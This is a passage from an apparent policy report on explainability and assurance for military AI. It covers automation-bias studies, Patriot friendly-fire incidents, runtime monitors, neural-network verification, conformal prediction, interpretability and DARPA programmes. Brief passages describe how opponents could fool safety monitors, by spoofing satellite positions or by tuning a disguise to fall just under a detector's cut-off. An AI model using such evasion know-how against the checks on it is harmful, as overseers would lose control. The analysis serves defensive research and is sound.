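The 62 participants looked at a grid on which a blue team was playing capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed a given set of rules would win the game for blue. Each person judged 30 cases, with the rules presented as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a plan in which blue lost. The average score was 45%. Since half the cases were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

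Participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This kind of error is dangerous in a safety check because the checker approves a system that can fail. Participants preferred the English version, but the study found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

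The game was artificial and the practice was brief, so the 45% doesn't estimate how often trained engineers would miss a fault in a real robot. The study had only 62 participants, so it could also have missed a modest difference between formats. Still, it is good evidence that people can read every line of a model without understanding what it permits. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. The researchers suggest showing example runs beside the rules and training people to look for ways to break them.

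### Better decisions or only more confidence

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It found that such tests were still rather sparse. The papers measured trust, understanding, usability or how well person and machine performed together. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring performance, because an explanation can increase trust even when the machine is wrong.

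*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier survey in which users tended to trust an explanation without a decision more than a decision without an explanation. In another study it covers, pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that matched their own way of making a diagnosis. But an explanation can match the user's own method and still support a wrong identification, as the red streak on the crutch does for a squad leader looking for a rifle.

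More recent work has not settled the question. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pools earlier studies of trust rather than decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured decisions but gave participants no explanations. Reviewing other research, they warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

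The effect of added confidence depends on how often alerts are correct. Suppose the heat map leads squad leaders to accept 90% of alerts instead of 70%, without making them better at telling correct alerts from wrong ones. At the militia outpost, where 98% of alerts are correct, they would accept about 20 more correct alerts in every 100 and almost no additional wrong ones. At the apartment block, where 32% are correct, they would accept about six more correct alerts and 14 more wrong ones. An experiment that included only correct alerts would make the heat map look successful.

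The 2024 study uses a better test, which asks people to predict the model's label after seeing a picture, the correct label and an explanation. A squad leader who has learned from the heat maps that the classifier tends to mislabel long thin objects should be able to predict that it will get the crutch wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

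The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% among people with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. This is only a weak reason for armies to be wary of very short AI courses, because the study compared people who already differed and didn't train anyone. Switching includes accepting correct advice, so the 25% isn't a rate of automation bias.

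Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. So for the squad, practice in recognizing rifles may help as much as lessons about neural networks.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with respondents to the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The last two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

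| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds in which people kept their answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

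The last row is weak evidence that soldiers ignore good advice. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, but it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so keeping the answer wasn't a rejection. The row is based on 516 cadet rounds, and the cadets would have received AI advice in only about 524 of the easier rounds altogether (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

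Training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took part three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who already knew more about AI. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment advisers described as tested were as likely to be wrong as those described as untested. An overconfident manufacturer can also more easily mislead soldiers who take test claims seriously.

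### The Patriot crews of 2003

Patriot crews faced a similar identification task during the Iraq war. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, and the system exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Register (2004) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's finding that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft after the Americans wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they might be the target. According to the ministry's accident summary, they had about one minute to decide.

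US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder. Its investigators found that the crew that fired on the aircraft had acted in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. The Register also quotes a description of the troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and without equipment that could have helped them recognize the Tornado.

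A Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to his aircraft carrier. In a third incident, reported by Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board's task force concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that the military couldn't combine data from the Patriot radar and other sensors.

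An explanation from the system might not have saved the Tornado. If the console had listed a fast approach and no reply to the identification signal as the system's reasons, both could still have been true of a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew needed to know that a missing reply is weak evidence when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, which training could have taught them. They also needed a second source of information about the aircraft. Without it, a greater role in choosing targets might only have meant that the crew, rather than the system, launched the missile.

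### Training with the failures left in

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits Pfaff's warning about reliable machines, and it also applies to training. If 1% of the drone's alerts are wrong, a soldier who sees 50 alerts in training has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one wrong alert.

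Instructors should therefore plant errors in exercises, based on the weaknesses that testers found, and afterwards show the squad what misled the drone. They also have to tell the squad how often such errors occur in actual use. Otherwise, soldiers who saw a wrong alert in every third exercise may reject too many correct alerts in a real building.

Soldiers can also make their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and the tablet could work the same way, showing the picture first and the label a few seconds later. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of making people engage critically with a machine's output and check it independently. The delay is acceptable when soldiers are judging one man in a corridor, but probably not when they are judging a crowd of 50.

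Wood would go much further than a course. He wants soldiers to train with a particular system and stay with it as its handlers. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog, whose handler can't know why it does things but learns when it is likely to misbehave. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but thinks a written description of them would be little use to a stranger.

The comparison supports long practice with one system, but unlike a dog's temperament, a drone's classifier can change overnight with an update. A handler who has learned that the classifier confuses crutches with rifles may then be wrong. Armies would have to retrain handlers after important updates, which is expensive if developers issue one every month. Software also has an advantage over dogs, because every drone with the same classifier shares its weaknesses, so one squad's discovery can help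 all the others.

### Whether explainability is necessary

Wood first points out that the question doesn't arise for many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, because they contain no AI. He expects most of the simpler AI systems in military use to be transparent, so the dispute is about opaque ones.

He argues that when an opaque weapon operates without human oversight, explanations are useless during the mission because nobody is there to read them. Explanations given in advance don't solve this, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. A full list of the factors that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a shortened one might leave out the factor that matters.

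Wood objects that when a person supervises the weapon, short explanations can mislead and long ones take too much time. The figures for the apartment block support his point about time. Judging its 293 alerts at ten seconds each takes about 49 minutes, and spending another ten seconds on each heat map would double that. He also worries that officials will treat explainability as a formality and deploy systems with poorly trained operators. He accepts that explanations are valuable to engineers who design systems or investigate faults.

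In an article for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan argues from the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians through reasonable judgement, weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. He doubts that commanders can do any of this properly if they don't know what information led to a recommendation or how the system weighed it. He regrets that NATO's revised AI strategy set no goals for explainability, which the original strategy had made a core principle.

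Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues that opacity makes outcomes harder to predict and makes it harder to hold people accountable after an attack. It says a legal requirement of "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system works, would prohibit some kinds of system and give courts and weapons reviewers something to examine. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis, concludes that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate international law. It recommends that states build in interpretability during development, but accepts that they must balance transparency against performance.

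Wood supports his view with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. He blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Kahn and colleagues use the same case as an example of too little trust, because Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The case is therefore weak evidence that crews trust machines too much, but it does support Wood's narrower claim that an opaque system didn't cause the disaster.

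### A weapon in flight and a target list

Suppose the armed version of the drone has lost its radio link and detects the man with the crutch. A heat map can't help, because nobody will see it before the drone attacks. Wood is right about this case. The commander had to make a judgement before launch, based on test results, the operating envelope and knowledge of who was likely to be in the building.

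Sullivan's legal objection still has some force. If the law requires someone to assess whether a particular person is taking part in the fighting, the commander can't satisfy it with a classifier that recognizes rifles, however well it explains its labels. The sensible conclusion is to keep such a weapon away from places where that judgement is needed. It could still attack radar stations far from civilians, for example. (Whether doctrine should always require a human decision is a separate question.)

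Article 36's concern about accountability also applies to the weapon in flight. If the drone kills the man, investigators will need its pictures, its classifier's outputs and the software version. Recording these takes none of the squad's time during the mission. The records may not show why the classifier mistook a crutch for a rifle, though research into how models work internally might eventually help explain such errors.

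Now suppose that software proposes 40 buildings as targets, and four analysts have an eight-hour shift to review them. That gives them 48 minutes for each building. One building is on the list because a phone linked to a militia member was there on three nights. An analyst finds that the militia member sold the phone a month ago. Wood's objections are much weaker in this case, because people have time to read the reasons and can act on them.

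The evidence behind the recommendation helped the analyst, whereas a perfect account of how the model weighed phone data against satellite images wouldn't have revealed the sale. The law likewise requires good reasons for attacking the building, which may differ from the model's reasons for listing it. Analysts could therefore use a fairly opaque model to nominate targets, provided they can see the underlying evidence and build the case for each attack themselves. If they can't, Sullivan's objection seems decisive, because they would be approving a conclusion they can't verify.

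This depends on analysts having enough time. Sullivan reports that Israeli officials credited one AI system with increasing the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. With 100 buildings a day, the same four analysts would have about 19 minutes for each. Some checks, such as finding out who owns a phone, may take longer, however clearly the software presents its evidence. A commander who wants them done will have to hire more analysts or accept a shorter list.

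## Choosing which technical research to fund

Better-trained squads and extra analysts can catch a system's mistakes, but the system will go on making them. A defence ministry can also fund research into preventing those mistakes or limiting the damage they do. It has five main options:

| Research option | What success would provide | State of the work | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | A vehicle stays within limits that instruments can measure | In service on F-16s since 2014 | Whether the instruments and assumptions are right |
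| Formal verification | A network obeys an exact rule for every input in a stated range | Wide ranges for tiny networks; slight changes to single pictures for large ones | Anything nobody can write as an exact rule |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A warning that evidence from testing may not apply | Usable, but needs tuning for each system | Dangerous inputs that look familiar |
| Uncertainty estimates | A known share of answers will be right | Sound mathematics for familiar data | Any change in conditions |
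| Interpretability | An account of how a model reached its output | Laboratory research | Whether the account is complete |

The firmest guarantees cover the narrowest questions, so a funder needs to know what each one leaves out.

### A monitor, a switching rule and a fallback

In runtime assurance, the checked component sits between the complex software and the machine it controls. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force, explains how to design this component. Suppose an uncrewed supply truck must not cross a ceasefire line. It drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², and takes half a second to start braking.

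1. *Monitor.* A small program reads the truck's position and speed ten times a second.
2. *Switching rule.* Before passing on a command from the driving software, the program predicts where the truck would be one step later and checks that it could still stop short of the line. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
3. *Fallback.* If not, a simple controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can.

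The distance the truck needs is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 60 m before the line. Since the truck covers 2 m between checks, the rule should trigger by 62 m. A truck 40 m from the line at this speed has broken no rule, but it can no longer avoid crossing. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that obey a limit now from the smaller set in which the fallback can keep the vehicle within that limit. The switching rule has to keep the truck in the smaller set. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the same one-step rule as a formula.

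This works whatever the driving software does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as that software becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it after an update. That is a large advantage for an army whose developers issue updates every month. According to the tutorial, however, engineers still need some confidence in the driving software itself.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the truck can brake at only 2 m/s² on mud, it needs 110 m to stop. A monitor that still assumed 4 m/s² would act only 60 m from the line, and the truck would cross it at about 14 m/s and stop 50 m beyond it. Engineers can prevent this by having the monitor always assume mud, but the truck will then stop needlessly early on dry roads.

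People may stop using a good safety system if it intervenes needlessly. F-16s have an automatic system that takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also studied when pilots diving at the ground felt they had to pull up, and treated an intervention as acceptable only if less than 1.5 seconds remained in which a recovery could succeed.

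*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies unsolved problems including chattering (rapid switching back and forth between control commands), the computation needed to predict every state a vehicle could reach, and rules that are too cautious for complicated dynamics. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work has focused on the vehicle itself, for example on avoiding collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

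### Limits that a monitor can't measure

Runtime assurance is well suited to keeping a truck from crossing a ceasefire line because the truck's instruments can measure its position, simple physics predicts where it will stop, and stopping is usually safe. No instrument can measure whether someone is a civilian, so a monitor enforcing "do not hit civilians" would need its own classifier.

Suppose the armed version of the squad's drone may attack only if two classifiers both label a person as armed, and each wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag 0.04% of unarmed people, around twice the limit the apartment block would require. In practice their errors won't be independent, because both would mistake a metal crutch in a dim corridor for a rifle. The second classifier would also raise the share of armed people the drone misses from 5% to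 almost 10%.

The fallback can also be dangerous. A truck that halts under artillery fire is an easy target and may block the vehicles behind it. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a holding circle, which is a poor choice near an enemy air-defence battery. If the armed drone holds fire, it protects the family behind the plasterboard wall but may leave the squad exposed.

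Opponents can also exploit the rule by feeding the truck a false satellite position, which can make it halt short of the line or drive across it. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and that attackers can target, and they advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. F-16 pilots can switch their system off or choose thinner safety margins for low flying, but an uncrewed truck has nobody aboard to make that choice when shelling starts.

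### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, such as turning hard left or carrying on. Testing every combination of 100 values for each number would take ten billion runs per network and still leave gaps between the values.

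A rule might be that the network never advises carrying on when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A program called a verifier tries to prove this by calculating limits on what each neuron can produce. If the limits are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into cases.

Suppose a toy network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and a verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so the verifier first adds these maximums and gets a limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. It then splits the range at zero. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, so the total is at most 1. The same holds in reverse when x is negative, which completes the proof. But 300 neurons that can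 each be on or off have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a useful verifier must rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes ten rules for ACAS Xu that produce 186 separate proof tasks. Researchers' first attempts at these tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each task.

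The largest network in that competition had 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the question about it was much narrower, namely whether slight changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph could change its label. Other tasks show how far the field is from verifying a drone in combat. Two networks of a more modern design had only two or three layers because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. In another task, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a hovering drone moves between two frames.

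Such a proof covers one picture whose correct label somebody already knows. It can show that a classifier's answer is stable, but the classifier may still consistently mistake a crutch for a rifle. The deeper problem is that nobody can define "a person holding a rifle" as a range of pixel values.

One way round this is to attach an image generator to the network. For a system that steers taxiing aircraft by camera, researchers replaced the camera with a generator controlled by four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. A verifier can handle ranges of four numbers, but its proof covers only scenes the generator can produce, which may exclude conditions such as snow.

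Verifiers also make mistakes. Under the competition's stricter scoring, three of the seven ranked tools together gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers on the main problems, 55 of them from a tool that searches by sampling and isn't presented as producing proofs. The winning tool gave no such answers. The organizers also found inputs that, because of rounding, broke a rule on one computer but not on another. A proof about the drone's network produced on an engineer's workstation may therefore not quite hold on the drone's onboard computer.

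Verification is most useful for small networks with physical inputs. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University contributed networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that identify safe states for simple control tasks. Verifiers must check these networks over every state within fixed bounds. If a network passes, a runtime monitor could use it to determine when to intervene, so verification and runtime monitoring are worth funding together.

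### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

For the drone's classifier, a funder may have to settle for statistical guarantees. One method, conformal prediction, replaces the single label with a list of the labels that remain plausible:

1. Take 999 labelled pictures that the classifier has not seen. For each, record 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these scores and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
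3. For each new picture, list every label whose score is 0.7 or less, meaning that the classifier gives it a probability of at least 30%.

If new pictures come from the same source as the 999, the list will include the correct label at least 95% of the time, however poor the classifier is. If the classifier gives a person a 60% probability of being armed, the list includes both labels, so the drone takes another look. The man with the crutch, at 91%, gets only the label "armed". That label is wrong, but the guarantee allows such errors up to 5% of the time.

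The 95% is also an average over everyone. In the apartment block, where 1% of people are armed, the lists could omit the correct label for every armed person and still contain the correct label 99% of the time. Developers can set separate cut-offs for armed and unarmed people if they have enough pictures of both. Kaulen and colleagues describe one tool that uses conformal prediction to analyse networks too large for its exact methods, though the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

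The guarantee lapses when conditions change, so a detector for such changes would be valuable. A common design compares the classifier's internal numbers for a new picture with those for its training pictures, and warns if the closest match is too far away. Developers might set the cut-off so that 1% of familiar pictures trigger a warning. At ten pictures a second, that is about six needless warnings a minute. Developers can reduce these by requiring several odd pictures in a row, but this delays real warnings.

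A detector can also fail to warn of a problem when a warning is most needed. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) consider a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics, partly because developers kept tuning it for the place where they tested it. A detector that compares pictures with the training data would not flag pictures of the tropics as unusual, because that data included the tropics.

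Better detectors therefore won't help much without field data to check them against. The National Academies committee called for aircraft and other platforms to record what their sensors saw when a model behaved unexpectedly, in a form that engineers can use for retraining. It judged the US Air Force unprepared for such frequent model updates. Paying for recorders and people to label the recordings would probably improve the drone more than paying for a new algorithm.

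### Reading a model's internal computations

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model turns its input into its output, which a heat map doesn't show. A researcher might find a group of neurons that responds strongly to long, straight, dark edges, then suppress that group and run the classifier on the crutch picture again. If the probability of "armed" drops from 91% to 20%, the classifier was relying heavily on those edges. Engineers could then add pictures of other harmless objects with such edges to the training set.

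This could reveal errors before the drone makes them in a real building, which a confidence figure or a fence around the mission area can't do. But it gives no guarantee, because the same neurons may respond to other things, and different neurons may matter in smoke. Suppressing neurons can also mislead, as covering part of a picture in grey can, because both are artificial. Researchers have traced some behaviours of language models to internal components, but they can't fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions.

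A funder can measure progress by having one team train a classifier with a hidden flaw, such as labelling anyone in a red hat as unarmed, and having other teams try to find it with and without the new methods. If the methods don't help the teams find a planted flaw, they are unlikely to expose flaws that nobody knows about.

Developers can also build a stage into a model that engineers can inspect. In a "concept bottleneck" model, the network first estimates named features, such as whether an object has a trigger, and then chooses a label using only those features. Engineers can see which feature the network got wrong and correct it. But they still can't see how the network recognizes a trigger, and the network can't base the label on any feature the designers forgot to name.

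### What governments have funded

DARPA has funded several of these options. Its Assured Autonomy programme followed Explainable AI and began seeking proposals in 2017. It aimed to provide continual assurance for machines with learned components by analysing them during design and monitoring them in operation. A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines neural networks with explicit rules. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the funders of their work on the verification competition.

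DARPA's newest programme of this kind, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, goes further by trying to build logical reasoning into the whole system, so that software can prove each conclusion automatically and show people the steps. Its official page, *CLARA*, criticizes the usual practice of adding reasoning software to a language model or similar system as a weak form of assurance. The intended uses include logistics, wargaming and "kill webs", networks that link sensors to weapons.

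Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, says such a system might, for example, contain a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Logic could prove that the system applied this rule to every bus it detected, but not that it detected every bus. Grosof, who manages the programme, also wants guardrails inside the models rather than outside them. That makes sense for rules about many interacting facts, but the truck's monitor works well because it is outside the driving software, so engineers can replace that software without changing the monitor.

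Grosof's slides set demanding targets. Conclusions must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems. Computing time must stay manageable as problems grow, which is hard because the probabilities of 600 yes-or-no facts can require 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ numbers are enough, or about 61,000. This saving depends on the groups really being independent, and on a battlefield a single jammer could corrupt all 60 at once.

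Grosof cites a 2015 pilot he took part in, on a US banking regulation, as evidence that such logic can work. He reports about 100 times fewer false alarms than with the existing, mostly manual process. But a banking regulation is already a written set of rules, so it is a much easier case than recognizing a gunman.

For its CLARA program, DARPA defines assurance as verifiability together with strong explainability to humans. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a prospective bidder asked whether logical proofs would suffice to show explainability, or whether teams should plan for the ethics approval that studies on people require. DARPA answered that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to plan for that approval. This seems a mistake unless the evaluators run such studies themselves,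 because Siu and colleagues found that people could read exact logical rules in full and still misjudge what they allowed.

DARPA (2026) scheduled a 22 June start, with 15 months of feasibility work followed by a nine-month proof of concept, so results are still some way off. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing site, each award is worth up to $2 million over those 24 months. That is at most about $83,000 a month, enough for a small team and a prototype but not for a system ready for service.

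A second programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), concerns generative AI, such as the models that advise headquarters. DARPA (2024) announced it to test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why it will do it. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* argues that current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, and that a model may answer differently if someone rewords the question. The crisis simulations support this criticism.

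Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract for the company to build an evaluation framework for the programme and test AI systems with it. Better measurement seems achievable, but a guarantee is much more ambitious, because it would have to specify which questions it covers, and a staff in a crisis may ask one it doesn't cover.

European public money has gone mainly into tools. PyRAT, from the French public research body CEA and Université Paris-Saclay, came third in the 2025 verification competition, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came fourth. The European aviation safety agency has studied formal methods for learned software with Collins Aerospace. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed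 £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a civilian programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees. None of this work is specifically about weapons, but a verifier written for airliners can also check a small network in a military drone.

### Open or classified work

CLARA requires participants to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The verification competition shows one benefit of openness. Rival teams' tools attempted the same public problems, and any tool that reported that a network broke a rule had to supply an input that proved it. A laboratory that tested its own tool in secret might never have noticed the wrong answers. Developers can still keep their source code secret and submit to open tests, as PyRAT's did.

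Openness also gives opponents information. If they know the exact cut-off of the drone's detector for unfamiliar inputs, they can adjust a disguise until it scores just below the cut-off. Open research on civilian pictures may also miss problems that appear only with military sensors.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified funding can restrict what university laboratories publish and who they collaborate with, and that military programmes often recruit civilian scientists without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. Funders have a practical reason to care about this as well as an ethical one, since a programme that deters good researchers will get worse results.

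The sensible policy is to publish methods, proofs and general test problems, and classify the settings, sensor data and known weaknesses of particular weapons. Funders could then pay a team with security clearances to repeat the open experiments on classified data and publish whether the method still worked, without revealing where it failed.

### General methods or one system at a time

The F-16's collision-avoidance system was designed to solve one specific problem. Researchers were measuring pilots' reactions for it in 1995, and it entered service in 2014. It relies on a single manoeuvre, whereas experimental versions for cargo aircraft and small drones may choose among three or more. The CLARA and AIQ programmes are meant to find methods that work for many systems.

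A rough calculation shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose $2 million buys either a monitor for one type of truck, with an 80% chance of success, or research into a general method that has a 5% chance of working on 30 types of vehicle. On average, the monitor would benefit 0.8 vehicle types and the general method 1.5. If the general method's chance is really 2%, its figure falls to 0.6. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one, and adapting the general method to each vehicle would take more money.

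A ministry with systems already in the field should probably spend most of its money on specific work, starting with monitors for measurable limits and recordings of how its classifiers perform in use. These projects are likely to help within a few years. Verification of small controllers deserves steady support, because the tools are improving and can check the monitors. Research on general guarantees and interpretability is unlikely to succeed, but it could matter a great deal for classifiers and language models, where the more mature methods offer least. It suits an agency such as DARPA, which can accept that most projects will fail.

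### Whether assurance speeds deployment

Much of this research aims to get AI into service sooner. Hobbs and colleagues recommend runtime assurance partly as a faster way to introduce advanced controllers. Military & Aerospace Electronics says CLARA is of interest because machine learning is hard to verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses.

Faster adoption can cancel out a gain in safety. Suppose a monitor reduces serious accidents from one in 1,000 missions to one in 5,000, and the army responds by flying 10,000 missions instead of 1,000. Judged by the accident rate alone, this would look like a fivefold improvement, but the expected number of accidents rises from one to two. The change might still be worthwhile if the missions spare soldiers a more dangerous job.

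A guarantee can also lead people to trust parts of a system it doesn't cover. An official who hears that the armed drone has "assured autonomy" may not ask whether the assurance applies to its flight path or its choice of targets. If it applies only to the flight path, the drone could stay inside its assigned building and still kill the man with the crutch.

The best reply is that armed forces are already fielding AI without waiting for assurance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI-enabled systems in service in several countries, including the Russian Lancet, an attack drone that reportedly uses AI to find targets and has been widely used in Ukraine. They also say rivalry gives states a reason to keep investing. If a military will field a system anyway, withholding the research only makes that system more dangerous.

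The funding decision depends on whether a lack of assurance is keeping a particular system out of service. It probably isn't for a language model that drafts staff papers. It may be one of the main obstacles for an armed drone in an inhabited apartment block, so funders should be much more careful about research that would make such a drone look acceptable without improving its choice of targets. They can reduce the risk by requiring every project to publish what its guarantee excludes and by paying a separate team to look for failures in the excluded cases.

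## Writing limits on use into doctrine

Research may take years to improve how a weapon chooses targets. Meanwhile, an army can make the weapon's effects more predictable by limiting where, when and against which targets its forces use it. The army writes these limits into its doctrine, the authoritative guidance on how its forces plan and fight.

### How a limit changes the odds

Suppose a large armed drone patrols farmland and attacks any rocket launcher it recognizes, without asking anyone. Assume that it encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, that it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly attacking each one, and that these chances are independent. Then:

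encounters = vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours

chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^encounters

If the drone patrols 5 km² for three hours, it has 30 encounters and about a 3% chance of at least one wrongful attack. If it patrols 1 km² for half an hour, it has one encounter and a 0.1% chance. The table adds two other limits. Attacking only tracked launchers is assumed to cut the error rate by 90%, because few civilian vehicles except diggers and some tractors have tracks. A supervisor is assumed to stop half of all wrongful attacks.

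| Rule for the patrol | Encounters | Chance of error at each | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km², 3 hours | 30 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 km², 3 hours | 6 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 km², half an hour | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 km², half an hour | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 km², 3 hours, tracked launchers only | 30 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 5 km², 3 hours, with a supervisor | 30 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

Tight limits also protect against bad estimates. If villagers start to flee and traffic rises to 40 vehicles per square kilometre per hour, the chance of at least one error rises to 45% on the large patrol but only 2% on the small one.

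However, an army gains little by dividing a large patrol into small ones. Thirty half-hour patrols of 1 km² each still bring 30 encounters in total, so the chance of an error is again 3%. The limit reduces harm if the commander has a reason to search one particular place at a particular time and leaves the rest alone. Short patrols also let people notice a mistake before the next launch.

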